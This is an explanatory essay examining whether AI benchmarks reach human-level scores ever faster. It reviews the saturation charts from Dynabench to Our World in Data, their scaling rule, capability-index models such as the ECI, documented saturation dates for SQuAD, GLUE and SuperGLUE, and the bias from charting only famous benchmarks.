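# Do AI benchmarks saturate ever faster? How the answer depends on which benchmarks are chosen

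## What do the charts of benchmark saturation show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, passages of text with questions about them, or mathematics problems, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said that models typically do very poorly on a new benchmark, developers keep improving them, and eventually they achieve "saturation". After that, the benchmark no longer measures progress.

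Since 2021, charts have plotted the saturation of many benchmarks side by side. The lines for the oldest benchmarks take many years to reach human level, while some of the newer ones take about one year. People often present these charts as evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Whether the charts can support that claim depends on what they plot and how their makers scaled it.

### Human level and the meanings of saturation

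Such a chart needs a human baseline for each benchmark, which is the score that stands for human performance on it. MATH, for example, is a set of mathematics word problems that range from primary-school questions to problems that would challenge winners of international competitions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that Yoshua Bengio and nearly a hundred colleagues wrote for governments, AI systems scored around 5% on MATH when it came out in 2021. Three years later, OpenAI's model o1 scored 94.8%, matching the human baseline set by a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

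On MATH, the frontier (the best AI performance available at a given date) went from 5% to human level in about three years. Those three years are MATH's time to human level, which is the time from a benchmark's release to the first AI score at or above its human baseline. People compare benchmarks by this time when they look at the charts.

People use "saturation" for three different events. In the charts, a benchmark saturates when an AI system reaches the human baseline. Elsewhere the word often means that scores have passed some fixed mark close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI, for instance, uses "saturate" for the stage at which gains slow down as models approach 100%. In a third usage, a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models from one another. Ruder points out in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (NLP is natural language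 processing, the branch of AI that deals with text) that as models get stronger, they differ on a smaller and smaller fraction of the examples.

These events can happen years apart. If the human baseline is 70% and the best model scores 72%, the benchmark has saturated in the charts' sense, but the best model could still gain 28 points and the benchmark may still rank models well. If the human baseline is 98% and every leading model scores between 96% and 97%, the benchmark no longer separates the best models, even though it hasn't saturated in the charts' sense. An average score can also hide differences between tasks. Ruder notes that models passed humans on most of the tasks in GLUE, a bundle of language-understanding tests, while a gap remained on some.

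### From a Facebook blog post to Our World in Data

The charts were first used to promote a different way of testing AI models. On 24 September 2020 Facebook's AI research group, now part of Meta, launched Dynabench, an online platform where people write test examples designed to fool the models. The announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), justified the project by saying that ordinary benchmarks "have been saturating faster and faster", meaning that models were reaching human level on them sooner. According to the announcement, researchers had needed about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to recognise, and about six years to surpass humans on ImageNet, a collection of photographs to label. GLUE had taken them about a year.

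*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, April 2021), a research paper about the platform of the same name, has a chart of benchmark saturation on its first page. The chart has six lines, one each for MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, Switchboard (transcribing conversational speech) and two versions of SQuAD (answering questions about a passage; the second version adds questions that the passage does not answer). The caption describes the selection only as "popular benchmarks".

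Potts (2021), a co-author of the paper, was already presenting the same six benchmarks under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever" in *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University on 2 April.

By 2023 Kiela considered the plot "hopelessly outdated". He published replacements with Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on Contextual AI's blog. They focused on well-known benchmarks for language models, including SuperGLUE (a harder successor to GLUE), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a scene) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks on which earlier models had trailed humans), and then overlaid the new lines on the old ones.

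Our World in Data's interactive chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data. It has 12 lines: the six from 2021, the three just named, and MMLU (exam-style questions across many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). On 3 December 2026, the page still gave 2 April 2024 as its last update, 3 January 2027 as its next, and 1998–2023 as the range of its data, so the chart shows no results from the last three years. Citations make it look more current because they give the date the page was retrieved.

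Our World in Data also changed the labels. SQuAD 1.1 became "Reading comprehension", HellaSwag became "Predictive reasoning", and GSM8K became "Math problem-solving". The new labels make the chart easier to read for people who have never heard of SQuAD, but they also make each crossing of the human line sound more significant. In SQuAD 1.1, the system can always copy the answer directly from the passage. Kiela and colleagues themselves stressed that they did not consider this format representative of question answering in general, or even of question answering from a supplied text. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, whose title quotes a *Nature* headline she disputes, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this kind of label a "wishful mnemonic", meaning a name for what a dataset's creators hope it tests.

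Others have extended the 2021 chart. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included a version that ran from 1998 to 2024. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report*, added MMLU, BIG-Bench (the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to the six original benchmarks. The Our World in Data version adds six benchmarks to the same original six, and only MMLU appears in both sets of additions. Neither selection is unreasonable, but the chart makers have chosen benchmarks for their fame from the start ("popular" in 2021, "well-known" in 2023), and none drew a sample from all the benchmarks that existed.

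METR uses the chart more sceptically in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It shows the chart near the top and writes in the caption that scores have risen rapidly on many benchmarks, but that it is hard to predict real-world usefulness from them. METR then proposes measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

### The scaling rule

Benchmarks use different units and start at different levels, so the makers of the chart had to convert them. Contextual AI gives the rule:

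$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{human}}{|\text{starting score} - \text{human}|}$$

Here "human" is the human baseline, and the starting score is the best AI result reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Suppose the starting score was 60, the human baseline is 90, and a later model scores 75. Its scaled score is (75 − 90) / |60 − 90| = −0.5, which means it has closed half the gap between the starting score and the human baseline. A model that scored 93 would have a scaled score of +0.1, slightly above the human baseline.

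Every benchmark therefore starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. Our World in Data multiplies by 100, so the same model would sit at −50. Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, a popular graphic made from the Contextual AI data, shifts the scale so that the start is 0% and human performance is 100%. The same model would appear there at 50%, which a casual reader could easily take to mean "half as good as a human", although it scored 75 against the humans' 90.

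The formula works only when higher scores are better. As Ruder explains, speech recognition settled on the word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and superfluous words by the length of the correct transcript, so lower scores are better. If the error rate is 5% for humans, 20% for the first system and 10% for the current one, the formula gives +0.33, which wrongly places the machine above human level. Converting the error rates to accuracy first (95%, 80% and 90%) gives the correct result, −0.33.

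The starting score doesn't affect the measured time to human level, because a line crosses zero on the day an AI system matches the human baseline. With a human baseline of 90, if the benchmark's creators had tried a stronger model and reported a starting score of 80 instead of 60, a later score of 85 would appear at −0.5 instead of −0.17, but the crossing date would be the same. Lowering the human baseline from 90 to 80, however, would make the crossing earlier, perhaps by years.

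The scaling does destroy information about distance. Imagine one benchmark on which the first AI system scores 88 and humans score 90, and another on which the first system scores 10 and humans again score 90. Both lines start at −1. A single point of improvement lifts the first line by 0.5 and the second by 0.0125. If both reach human level after two years, the two lines look equally steep, even though AI systems gained two points on one benchmark and eighty on the other. (Raw points are not a common measure of difficulty either, since the last two points on one test can be harder to get than eighty on another. The chart simply has no such measure.)

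Each completed line climbs exactly one unit, so its average steepness is one divided by the number of years it took. A steep line therefore shows a short time, which can mean that AI systems improved quickly or that they needed to improve only a little.

### What the makers claimed

Kiela and colleagues wrote in the first sentence of their paper that machine learning models used to take "decades" to surpass estimates of human performance on benchmark tasks, but that this milestone is now "routinely reached within just a few years for newer datasets".

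This claim compares old benchmarks with new ones, and it is fairly modest, since it concerns "estimates" of human performance and "a few years" is a broad range. If anything, "decades" is too loose. The longest wait in the 2020 announcement is 18 years, for MNIST, and Ruder reads the 2021 chart as showing more than 15 years for MNIST and Switchboard, against about one year for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. ImageNet falls in between at six years, so the evidence about old benchmarks comes from only two of them, or three if ImageNet counts as old.

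Kiela and colleagues used the chart to criticize static benchmarks, whose questions never change after release, rather than to present good news about machines. Directly after it, they wrote that one "might be forgiven for thinking" that NLP had produced models with human-like language capabilities, but that practitioners knew the field was far from that goal. Kiela repeated the complaint to *Science* in 2022, in a passage that Slashdot's *Computers Ace IQ Tests But Still Make Dumb Mistakes* excerpted: "Benchmarks made it look like our models were already better than humans."

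They had good evidence for this. One standard task in NLP is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The best models of the time could score more than 90% on two well-known benchmarks for this task. When people wrote new examples specifically to fool models, state-of-the-art systems could not get above 50% in the later rounds, where random guessing gets about a third right. Potts's talk included a similar demonstration for SQuAD. A passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks supports the answer "John Elway", but when it includes an extra, irrelevant sentence about an invented quarterback called Leland Stanford, the model answers "Leland Stanford". Of the 16 systems tested this way, the one with the highest ordinary score fell from 81.1 to 39.4.

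Meta AI's announcement suggests that flaws in the datasets let models score well with little understanding. In one popular reasoning dataset, a model could often guess the right label for a pair of sentences from the second sentence alone. In a dataset of questions about images, the answer to "how many" questions was frequently "2". Kiela and colleagues concluded that flaws like these made benchmarks "artificially easy".

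The chart's own makers therefore attributed some of the quick results to defects in the tests. Old benchmarks presumably had flaws too, so flaws can explain the shrinking times only if they became worse or models came to exploit them sooner. Ruder suggests something close to the second explanation. He says researchers identified the quirks of recent datasets much more quickly than those of earlier ones, and he counts this among the reasons models reached human level so fast on the newer benchmarks. This is plausible, but he does not estimate the size of the effect.

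The complaint that models are brittle is also somewhat outdated. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 variants that should not affect the answer (a paraphrase, some random characters, a different temperature setting). A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. On IMDB, an easy dataset of film reviews where models score 95–97%, the share of such questions was between 81% and 94%; chance agreement at those success rates would give 33–54%. Over all datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. So models seem to be stable on tasks they have mastered. The experiment covers only light changes, and according to the paper the result may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, which were the focus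 of Dynabench. A model that relies on a shortcut could also give the same answer 24 times.

### Two stronger readings

The chart makers' claim that AI once took decades to reach human level on a benchmark and now takes a few years could be true even if the pace changed only once. Suppose AI took 18, 16, 2, 3, 2 and 3 years to reach human level on six successive benchmarks. The claim would fit these numbers, even though progress hasn't sped up since the third benchmark.

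Taken literally, phrases like "faster and faster" and "faster than ever" mean something stronger, that each new benchmark saturates faster than the last. The makers' own update already gave mixed evidence for this in 2023. Models had reached human level on GLUE within a year and on SuperGLUE even faster, which fits the claim. But the curves for the much harder benchmarks introduced in response were "comparatively less steep, albeit slightly", and on BIG-Bench Hard, models were still some way below the human baseline. Contextual AI nevertheless judged that the time from introducing a benchmark to solving it was still very different from what it had been "before the AI revolution".

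Part of the flattening had to do with a change in how researchers tested models. The models that saturated GLUE had trained on examples of its tasks. After GPT-3, researchers increasingly tested models with only a handful of worked examples in the prompt, or none, which is harder. The *International AI Safety Report* adds a related caution about its own version of the chart, that many of the early results come from systems that were not general-purpose. A line from the 2000s typically follows programs built only to read digits, while one from the 2020s may follow models that also write essays and software. If anything, this makes the recent saturation times more impressive, but it also means that the lines do not track the progress of a single kind of system.

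Some readers also take the charts as evidence that AI progress as a whole is accelerating. According to Contextual AI, "key scientists and publications" had used the 2021 figure to demonstrate this, and it gives the 2022 *Science* feature as an example. The caption on the Safety Report's version says that performance "has advanced rapidly", but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary for clients, *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, uses the graph to illustrate "the accelerating pace" at which AI reaches human performance. Progress can be rapid without accelerating, which would require the frontier to rise faster now than it did before.

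The chart alone cannot show whether AI is improving faster, because its scaling removes the distance between the frontier and the human baseline at each benchmark's release. Even if AI improved at the same rate every year, the lines would get steeper if new benchmarks came out with the frontier already closer to the human baseline.

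## What sets the time a benchmark takes to reach human level?

The time to human level depends on how far AI systems have to improve and how fast they improve. The distance is the gap at release, measured from the frontier on the day a benchmark appears to the level an AI system needs to match the human baseline. The speed is the pace, which is how much the frontier rises per year. If both use the same capability scale and the pace stays constant, then

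$$\text{time to human level} = \frac{\text{gap at release}}{\text{pace}}$$

Take three invented benchmarks, on a scale where capability comes in points:

| Invented benchmark | Gap at release | Pace | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 points | 14 points a year | 2 years |
| Small gap | 14 points | 14 points a year | 1 year |
| Fast pace | 28 points | 28 points a year | 1 year |

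The small-gap and fast-pace benchmarks both take half as long as the original to reach human level, the first because its creators set a nearer target while AI progress continued at the same speed, and the second because AI progress doubled in speed.

These two benchmarks produce the same line on the saturation charts, from −1 to 0 in one year, because the scaling removes differences in the size of the gap. A mixture of the two causes would also produce that line, since a gap of 21 points closes in one year at 21 points a year.

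### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

To separate the gap to human level from the pace of improvement, researchers need a single scale that covers all the models and benchmarks. No one benchmark is enough, because each measures only a limited range of ability. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 92% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 1% on the competition-style mathematics problems of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the harder FrontierMath.

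Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many such ranges together. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. They gave each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The equation that connects them is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

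where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Far below that level every model scores close to 0%, and far above it every model scores close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise in between. (Psychologists use nearly the same equation, under the name item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.)

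The method works because some models have scores on several benchmarks. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it about 20 points above A in capability, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it about 20 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore about 40 points harder than the easy one. If model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is about 40 points more capable than model A, even though nobody tested A and C on the same benchmark.

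In practice, nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The search didn't use release dates, so the rise in estimated capabilities over time isn't built into the method.

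The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, as with temperature. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match, would leave every predicted score the same. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The invented pace of 14 points a year is realistic on the ECI, because Ho and colleagues put the frontier's average pace since 2023 at 0.55 of their units a year, which is roughly 13 ECI points.

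### From a human score to a gap

The equation predicts a score from a capability. To find the gap at release, one has to run it backwards. Let $h$ be the human baseline as a fraction, so that 90% is 0.9, and let $C_h$ be the capability at which an AI system should match it:

$$h = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_h - D_b)\big)$$

The inverse of $\sigma$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$. Applying it to both sides and solving for $C_h$ gives

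$$C_h = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

If $F$ is the frontier's capability on the release date, the gap at release is $C_h - F$. Dividing this gap by the pace gives the time to human level.

The original benchmark from the table could have a difficulty of 140, a slope of 0.1 and a human baseline of 90%. The natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2, and dividing by the slope gives 22, so an AI system needs a capability of 140 + 22 = 162 to match the baseline. If the frontier stands at 134 on the release date and rises 14 points a year, it takes two years to close the 28-point gap. With a human baseline of 50%, the required capability would be 140, and the frontier would close the 6-point gap in about five months.

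This calculation uses the human baseline only as a score on one benchmark, so it doesn't require giving humans a position on the capability scale. Humans don't fit that scale well. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* entered groups of people into the data as if they were models. With only technical and scientific benchmarks, the groups ranked in the expected order: average humans at 0.55 in the paper's units, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. With all the benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts. This happened because average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests that are easy for people but hard for AI, and the method gives a high capability estimate to any group that scores well on tests that are hard for AI.

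### Why the slope matters

Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can take very different times to rise from low to high. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI.

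How steeply scores rise as models improve depends on how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If a thousand questions are all about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they reach the necessary level, and soon afterwards they solve nearly all of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, each improvement adds only a few more correct answers. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a trade-off for benchmark builders. Similar questions measure small differences between models precisely, but only within a narrow range. Mixed questions cover a wide range, but the results are noisier because few of the questions are at any one level of difficulty.

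The slope also explains why it wouldn't help to plot the original scores instead of the scaled ones. If $s$ is the frontier's score on the release date, the difficulty drops out of the calculation:

$$\text{gap at release} = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\left(\ln\frac{h}{1-h} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

Doubling the slope halves the gap if the starting score and human baseline stay the same. Suppose the small-gap benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and the fast-pace benchmark a slope of 0.1, and both start at 35% with a human baseline of 90%. The best model would score 69% on each after six months and 90% after a year. The two curves would be identical throughout, because with the same starting score, the scores on one benchmark depend only on the slope multiplied by the pace.

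Results on other benchmarks can help show whether scores on one benchmark rose quickly because the frontier is rising twice as fast or because that benchmark has a steep slope. A faster frontier should make scores climb faster on the other benchmarks too, whereas a steep slope affects only the benchmark that has it. Ho and colleagues make the same point about speed-ups in general, writing that without knowing the slopes and relative difficulties, seeing many benchmarks saturate in quick succession "may thus be somewhat misleading".

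There is some evidence that slopes have become steeper. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay that criticises scales like the ECI, finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If that is right, a benchmark with a given starting score and human baseline would now take a third less time to reach human level, say 12 months instead of 18, even if capabilities improved at the same pace. But the slopes and capabilities are estimated in the same fit, so an error in one can lead to an error in the other.

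### Where the arithmetic becomes unreliable

Lewis's main objection is to the scale itself, because scores show which of two models is better but not by how much, unless one assumes a particular curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). The choice of curve matters for human baselines because they are often high. On the straight line, going from 70% to 90% takes exactly as much extra capability as going from 50% to 70%, while on the S-curve it takes about 60% more.

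Changing the scale wouldn't change the date on which a benchmark reaches human level, but it could change the explanation. Suppose the frontier stands at 134 when the small-gap benchmark appears, and a new scale counts every point above 134 double. The gap becomes 28 points and the pace 28 points a year, so the small-gap benchmark has become the fast-pace one. Real measures can differ in a similar way. The capability scale correlates well with METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but only after one takes the logarithm of that length. A steady rise in capability points therefore corresponds to task lengths that keep doubling, which looks like accelerating progress when measured in hours.

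Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, and worries more that people design new benchmarks around whatever current models are good at. Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by estimating the pace for 100 random selections. The estimates mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, which suggests that no single benchmark has much influence. But random selections keep roughly the same mix of old and new benchmarks, so the check doesn't settle Lewis's worry.

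Models with nearly the same ECI can also have different strengths. In the *Interpreting ECI* data, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet have ECIs of 136.4 and 136.2, but the DeepSeek model scores 51% on OTIS Mock AIME and Claude scores 22%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. These differences matter for saturation because the time to human level is measured to the *first* AI score that matches the human baseline. That score may well come from a model that is unusually good at the benchmark, months before general capability reaches the required level.

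One remedy is to use several scales. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates each model's ability separately for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. In its late-August 2026 estimates, models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge but still trailed the experts on abstract puzzles. So the best models can be above human level on one benchmark and below it on another released the same day. Using four scales requires more assumptions, because the average model or human group had only about six scores. Without extra assumptions about which humans and models should be better, repeated runs of the method produced different versions of the four abilities.

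Developers may also train for well-known benchmarks, which would make scores on them rise faster than general capability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks for which a major AI company had reported results with benchmarks for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to about two and a half months of average progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave similar differences, so this is weak evidence of an effect, though it doesn't rule out a larger one on a few famous tests.

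The equation is also unreliable near the top and bottom of a benchmark. Three volunteers scored 100% on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, and the equation gives an infinite capability for a human baseline of 100%. Some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%. A model that guesses on four-option questions averages 25%, not 0%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well. That would make recent gaps look too large and partly hide any tendency to build benchmarks closer to the frontier.

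### When the pace changes

Dividing the gap by the pace gives the exact time only if the pace is constant. Otherwise, one has to add up the frontier's progress month by month until it equals the gap. The pace does seem to have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

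A single jump in the pace of progress would make successive benchmarks seem to saturate faster and faster, because those released shortly before the jump would be only partly affected by it. Suppose the best score on every benchmark starts 28 points below human level, and the pace jumps from 14 to 28 points a year on 1 January 2024. A benchmark released in January 2022 still takes two years to reach human level. One from January 2023 gains 14 points in its first year and the other 14 in the next six months, so it takes a year and a half. One from January 2024 takes a year.

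The frontier also rises in steps, because it moves only when someone releases a better model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions GPT-4's "record run" at the top of the ECI, during which the frontier on that scale did not move. The steps mostly average out over a large gap, but they can determine the time to human level when the gap is small. If a benchmark has a gap of 5 points and the next leading model improves the frontier by 8, the benchmark reaches human level when that model is released, which could take a week or most of a year.

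## Does the pattern hold when other benchmarks are plotted?

Readers of the saturation charts have to estimate how long AI took to reach human level on each benchmark from the length of a line. For 7 of the 12 benchmarks in Our World in Data's version, papers and leaderboards give dates or at least rough durations, so readers can check whether the times keep shrinking.

### When the charted benchmarks reached human level

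The two versions of SQuAD have the best records, because Stanford University runs a leaderboard that lists a date and two scores for every system. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) gives the release month of the first version, and Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* gives the date of the human baseline for the second. Microsoft announced the date its model MT-DNN passed the human baseline on GLUE. For SuperGLUE, the AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI trends, gives the launch date, and *DeBERTa* (2020), a paper about another Microsoft model, gives the date a model passed the human baseline.

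The figures for the three oldest benchmarks are rough. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) cites papers from 1992, 1998 and 2009 for them. The durations are estimates from Meta AI's Dynabench announcement and from Ruder.

| Benchmark | Released | Reached human baseline | Time to human level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | no exact date | over 15 years | Thrush and colleagues; Ruder |
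| MNIST | 1998 | about 2016 | about 18 years | Thrush and colleagues; Meta AI |
| ImageNet | 2009 | about 2015 | about 6 years | Thrush and colleagues; Meta AI |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 3 January 2018 or 26 September 2018 | 19 or 27 months | Rajpurkar and colleagues; Stanford University |
| GLUE | early 2018 | 6 June 2019 | 13–17 months | Microsoft |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 20 March 2019 | 9 months | Gradient Flow; Stanford University |
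| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 29 December 2020 | 19–20 months | AI Index; *DeBERTa* |

SQuAD 1.1 has two dates because the leaderboard scores answers in two ways. "Exact match" counts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, and an AI system first beat the human score on this measure (82.3) in January 2018. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and no system beat the human score on it (91.2) until September 2018.

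One could also defend a third date. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues put human performance at 86.8% in *SQuAD*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, well below the F1 figure that the leaderboard later used. A system passed 86.8 on 17 November 2017, after 17 months. So even for this very well-documented benchmark, the time to human level varies by ten months depending on the human score and measure chosen.

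In 2023, Contextual AI drew curves for the other five benchmarks on the chart, but its post gives no crossing dates for them. Contextual AI called HellaSwag, released in 2019, "basically solved now".

### One break or a steady decline?

Without MNIST and Switchboard, ImageNet is the only benchmark in the table that took more than 27 months. The times for the remaining five, in order of release, are six years, 19 months (or 27), 13–17 months, 9 months and 19–20 months. They shrink up to SQuAD 2.0, but SuperGLUE, released three years after SQuAD 1.1, took about as long as SQuAD 1.1 did on exact match.

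Among benchmarks released since 2016, there is no sign that saturation times kept shrinking, and the later ones may have taken longer. HellaSwag may have lasted about four years, although models could have reached its human baseline some time before Contextual AI's post. MATH, which isn't on Our World in Data's chart, lasted about three years from 2021. This is weak evidence in either direction, since it comes from half a dozen benchmarks that weren't chosen at random.

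The older benchmarks also fit the idea of a single break quite well. AI systems took 18 years to reach human level on MNIST and 6 on ImageNet, but MNIST was released 11 years earlier. They therefore reached human level on both at nearly the same time, around 2015 and 2016, and almost all of the 12-year difference comes from the release dates.

One would expect this if a single advance solved old and new image benchmarks together. Later benchmarks would then have taken less time to solve only because they came out closer to that advance. The obvious candidate is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

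Scores on language benchmarks jumped in 2018, when researchers began to train models on large amounts of ordinary text before adapting them to particular tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) lists GLUE scores of 66.5 for a system based on the early model ELMo, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT and 80.2 for Google's BERT. On SQuAD 2.0, the best F1 score in mid-September 2018 was 77.1. BERT scored 83.1 on 8 November, and a system built on BERT passed the human baseline of 89.5 the following March.

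The timing of this leap probably explains much of why SQuAD 2.0 was saturated so quickly. The benchmark came out about four months before BERT, so its creators set the difficulty for weaker systems. SuperGLUE came out after BERT, so its creators could check in advance that the tasks were hard for BERT.

Saturation times have not kept falling. Someone who thinks saturation is speeding up could reply that creators have made later benchmarks harder, so equal times now require faster progress. That may well be true, but it's a claim about the pace of AI progress, and supporting it would require measuring how far models were from saturating each benchmark at its release.

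### Did SuperGLUE fall faster than GLUE?

Contextual AI wrote that models saturated GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE "even faster". Neither claim matches the dates. If "early 2018" means January to April, GLUE lasted 13 to 17 months and SuperGLUE lasted at least 19.

Other accounts differ only slightly on how long models took to beat the human score on SuperGLUE. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that they did so within eighteen months, a figure it takes from the paper that introduced BIG-Bench. *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* (Endicott) credits a Google system with beating the human score first, on 5 January 2021. A single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 against the humans' 89.8 a week earlier, and a combination of DeBERTa models took the lead with 90.3 a day later. In every account, SuperGLUE took longer than GLUE.

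The error may come from rounding. Thrush and colleagues, whose team included Kiela, gave the time for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE as "about a year" each. At that level of precision the three are equal, and one cannot say which was fastest. (Contextual AI might also have used a later starting date for SuperGLUE, but its post doesn't mention one.)

SuperGLUE's creators had tried to make it last. They received about 30 proposals for tasks, tested a BERT-based system on the suitable ones, and dropped those that were too easy for it. By the dates above, this made the benchmark last between two and seven months longer.

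The date when AI passed the human baseline on GLUE depended heavily on one of its nine tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which estimated human performance on GLUE, reported that the best AI score on 24 May 2019 was 83.9. Thirteen days later MT-DNN scored 87.6, against 87.1 for humans. According to Microsoft, a new method had raised the model's result on the pronoun task from 65.1 to 89.0. GLUE's score is an equally weighted average of its tasks, so this improvement added about 2.7 points. Without it, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, below the human baseline.

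### Why famous old benchmarks may be unusual

The charts' makers chose famous benchmarks. That choice alone could make saturation times appear to shrink, because people remember an old benchmark partly for how long it lasted.

Suppose ten benchmarks came out in 1998. AI systems reached human level on nine of them within two years, and researchers moved on. The tenth took 18 years, during which thousands of papers used it. A chart of popular benchmarks drawn in 2021 would probably include only the tenth. If ten benchmarks with the same mix of difficulty came out in 2018, the nine easy ones would still be well known in 2021. The chart would show the time to reach human level falling from 18 years to two, although the typical benchmark took two years in both periods.

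The chart's old lines could be accurate and still misleading. MNIST did take a long time to saturate, but it may not have been typical of the benchmarks of its day.

This argument needs examples, such as tasks from the 1990s on which machines matched people within a year or two. Such examples are hard to find for the same reason they would be missing from the chart, and without them we can only guess the size of the effect. Some old benchmarks may also have stayed famous for other reasons, such as being small and easy to use.

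Our World in Data's chart also leaves out a more recent benchmark that was solved quickly. It includes HellaSwag but not SWAG, its easier predecessor from 2018. *GLUE Human Baseline* reports that BERT, released the same year, did better on SWAG than individual human experts. Adding SWAG would make recent solving times look even shorter, so leaving it out makes the speed-up look smaller. Some quickly solved benchmarks from recent years are thus also left out because they are less well known. This effect is probably stronger for the 1990s, because people have had much longer to forget those benchmarks.

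### Thousands of vision and language benchmarks

One way to avoid selecting benchmarks by fame is to include as many as possible. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, the largest database of AI results at the time.

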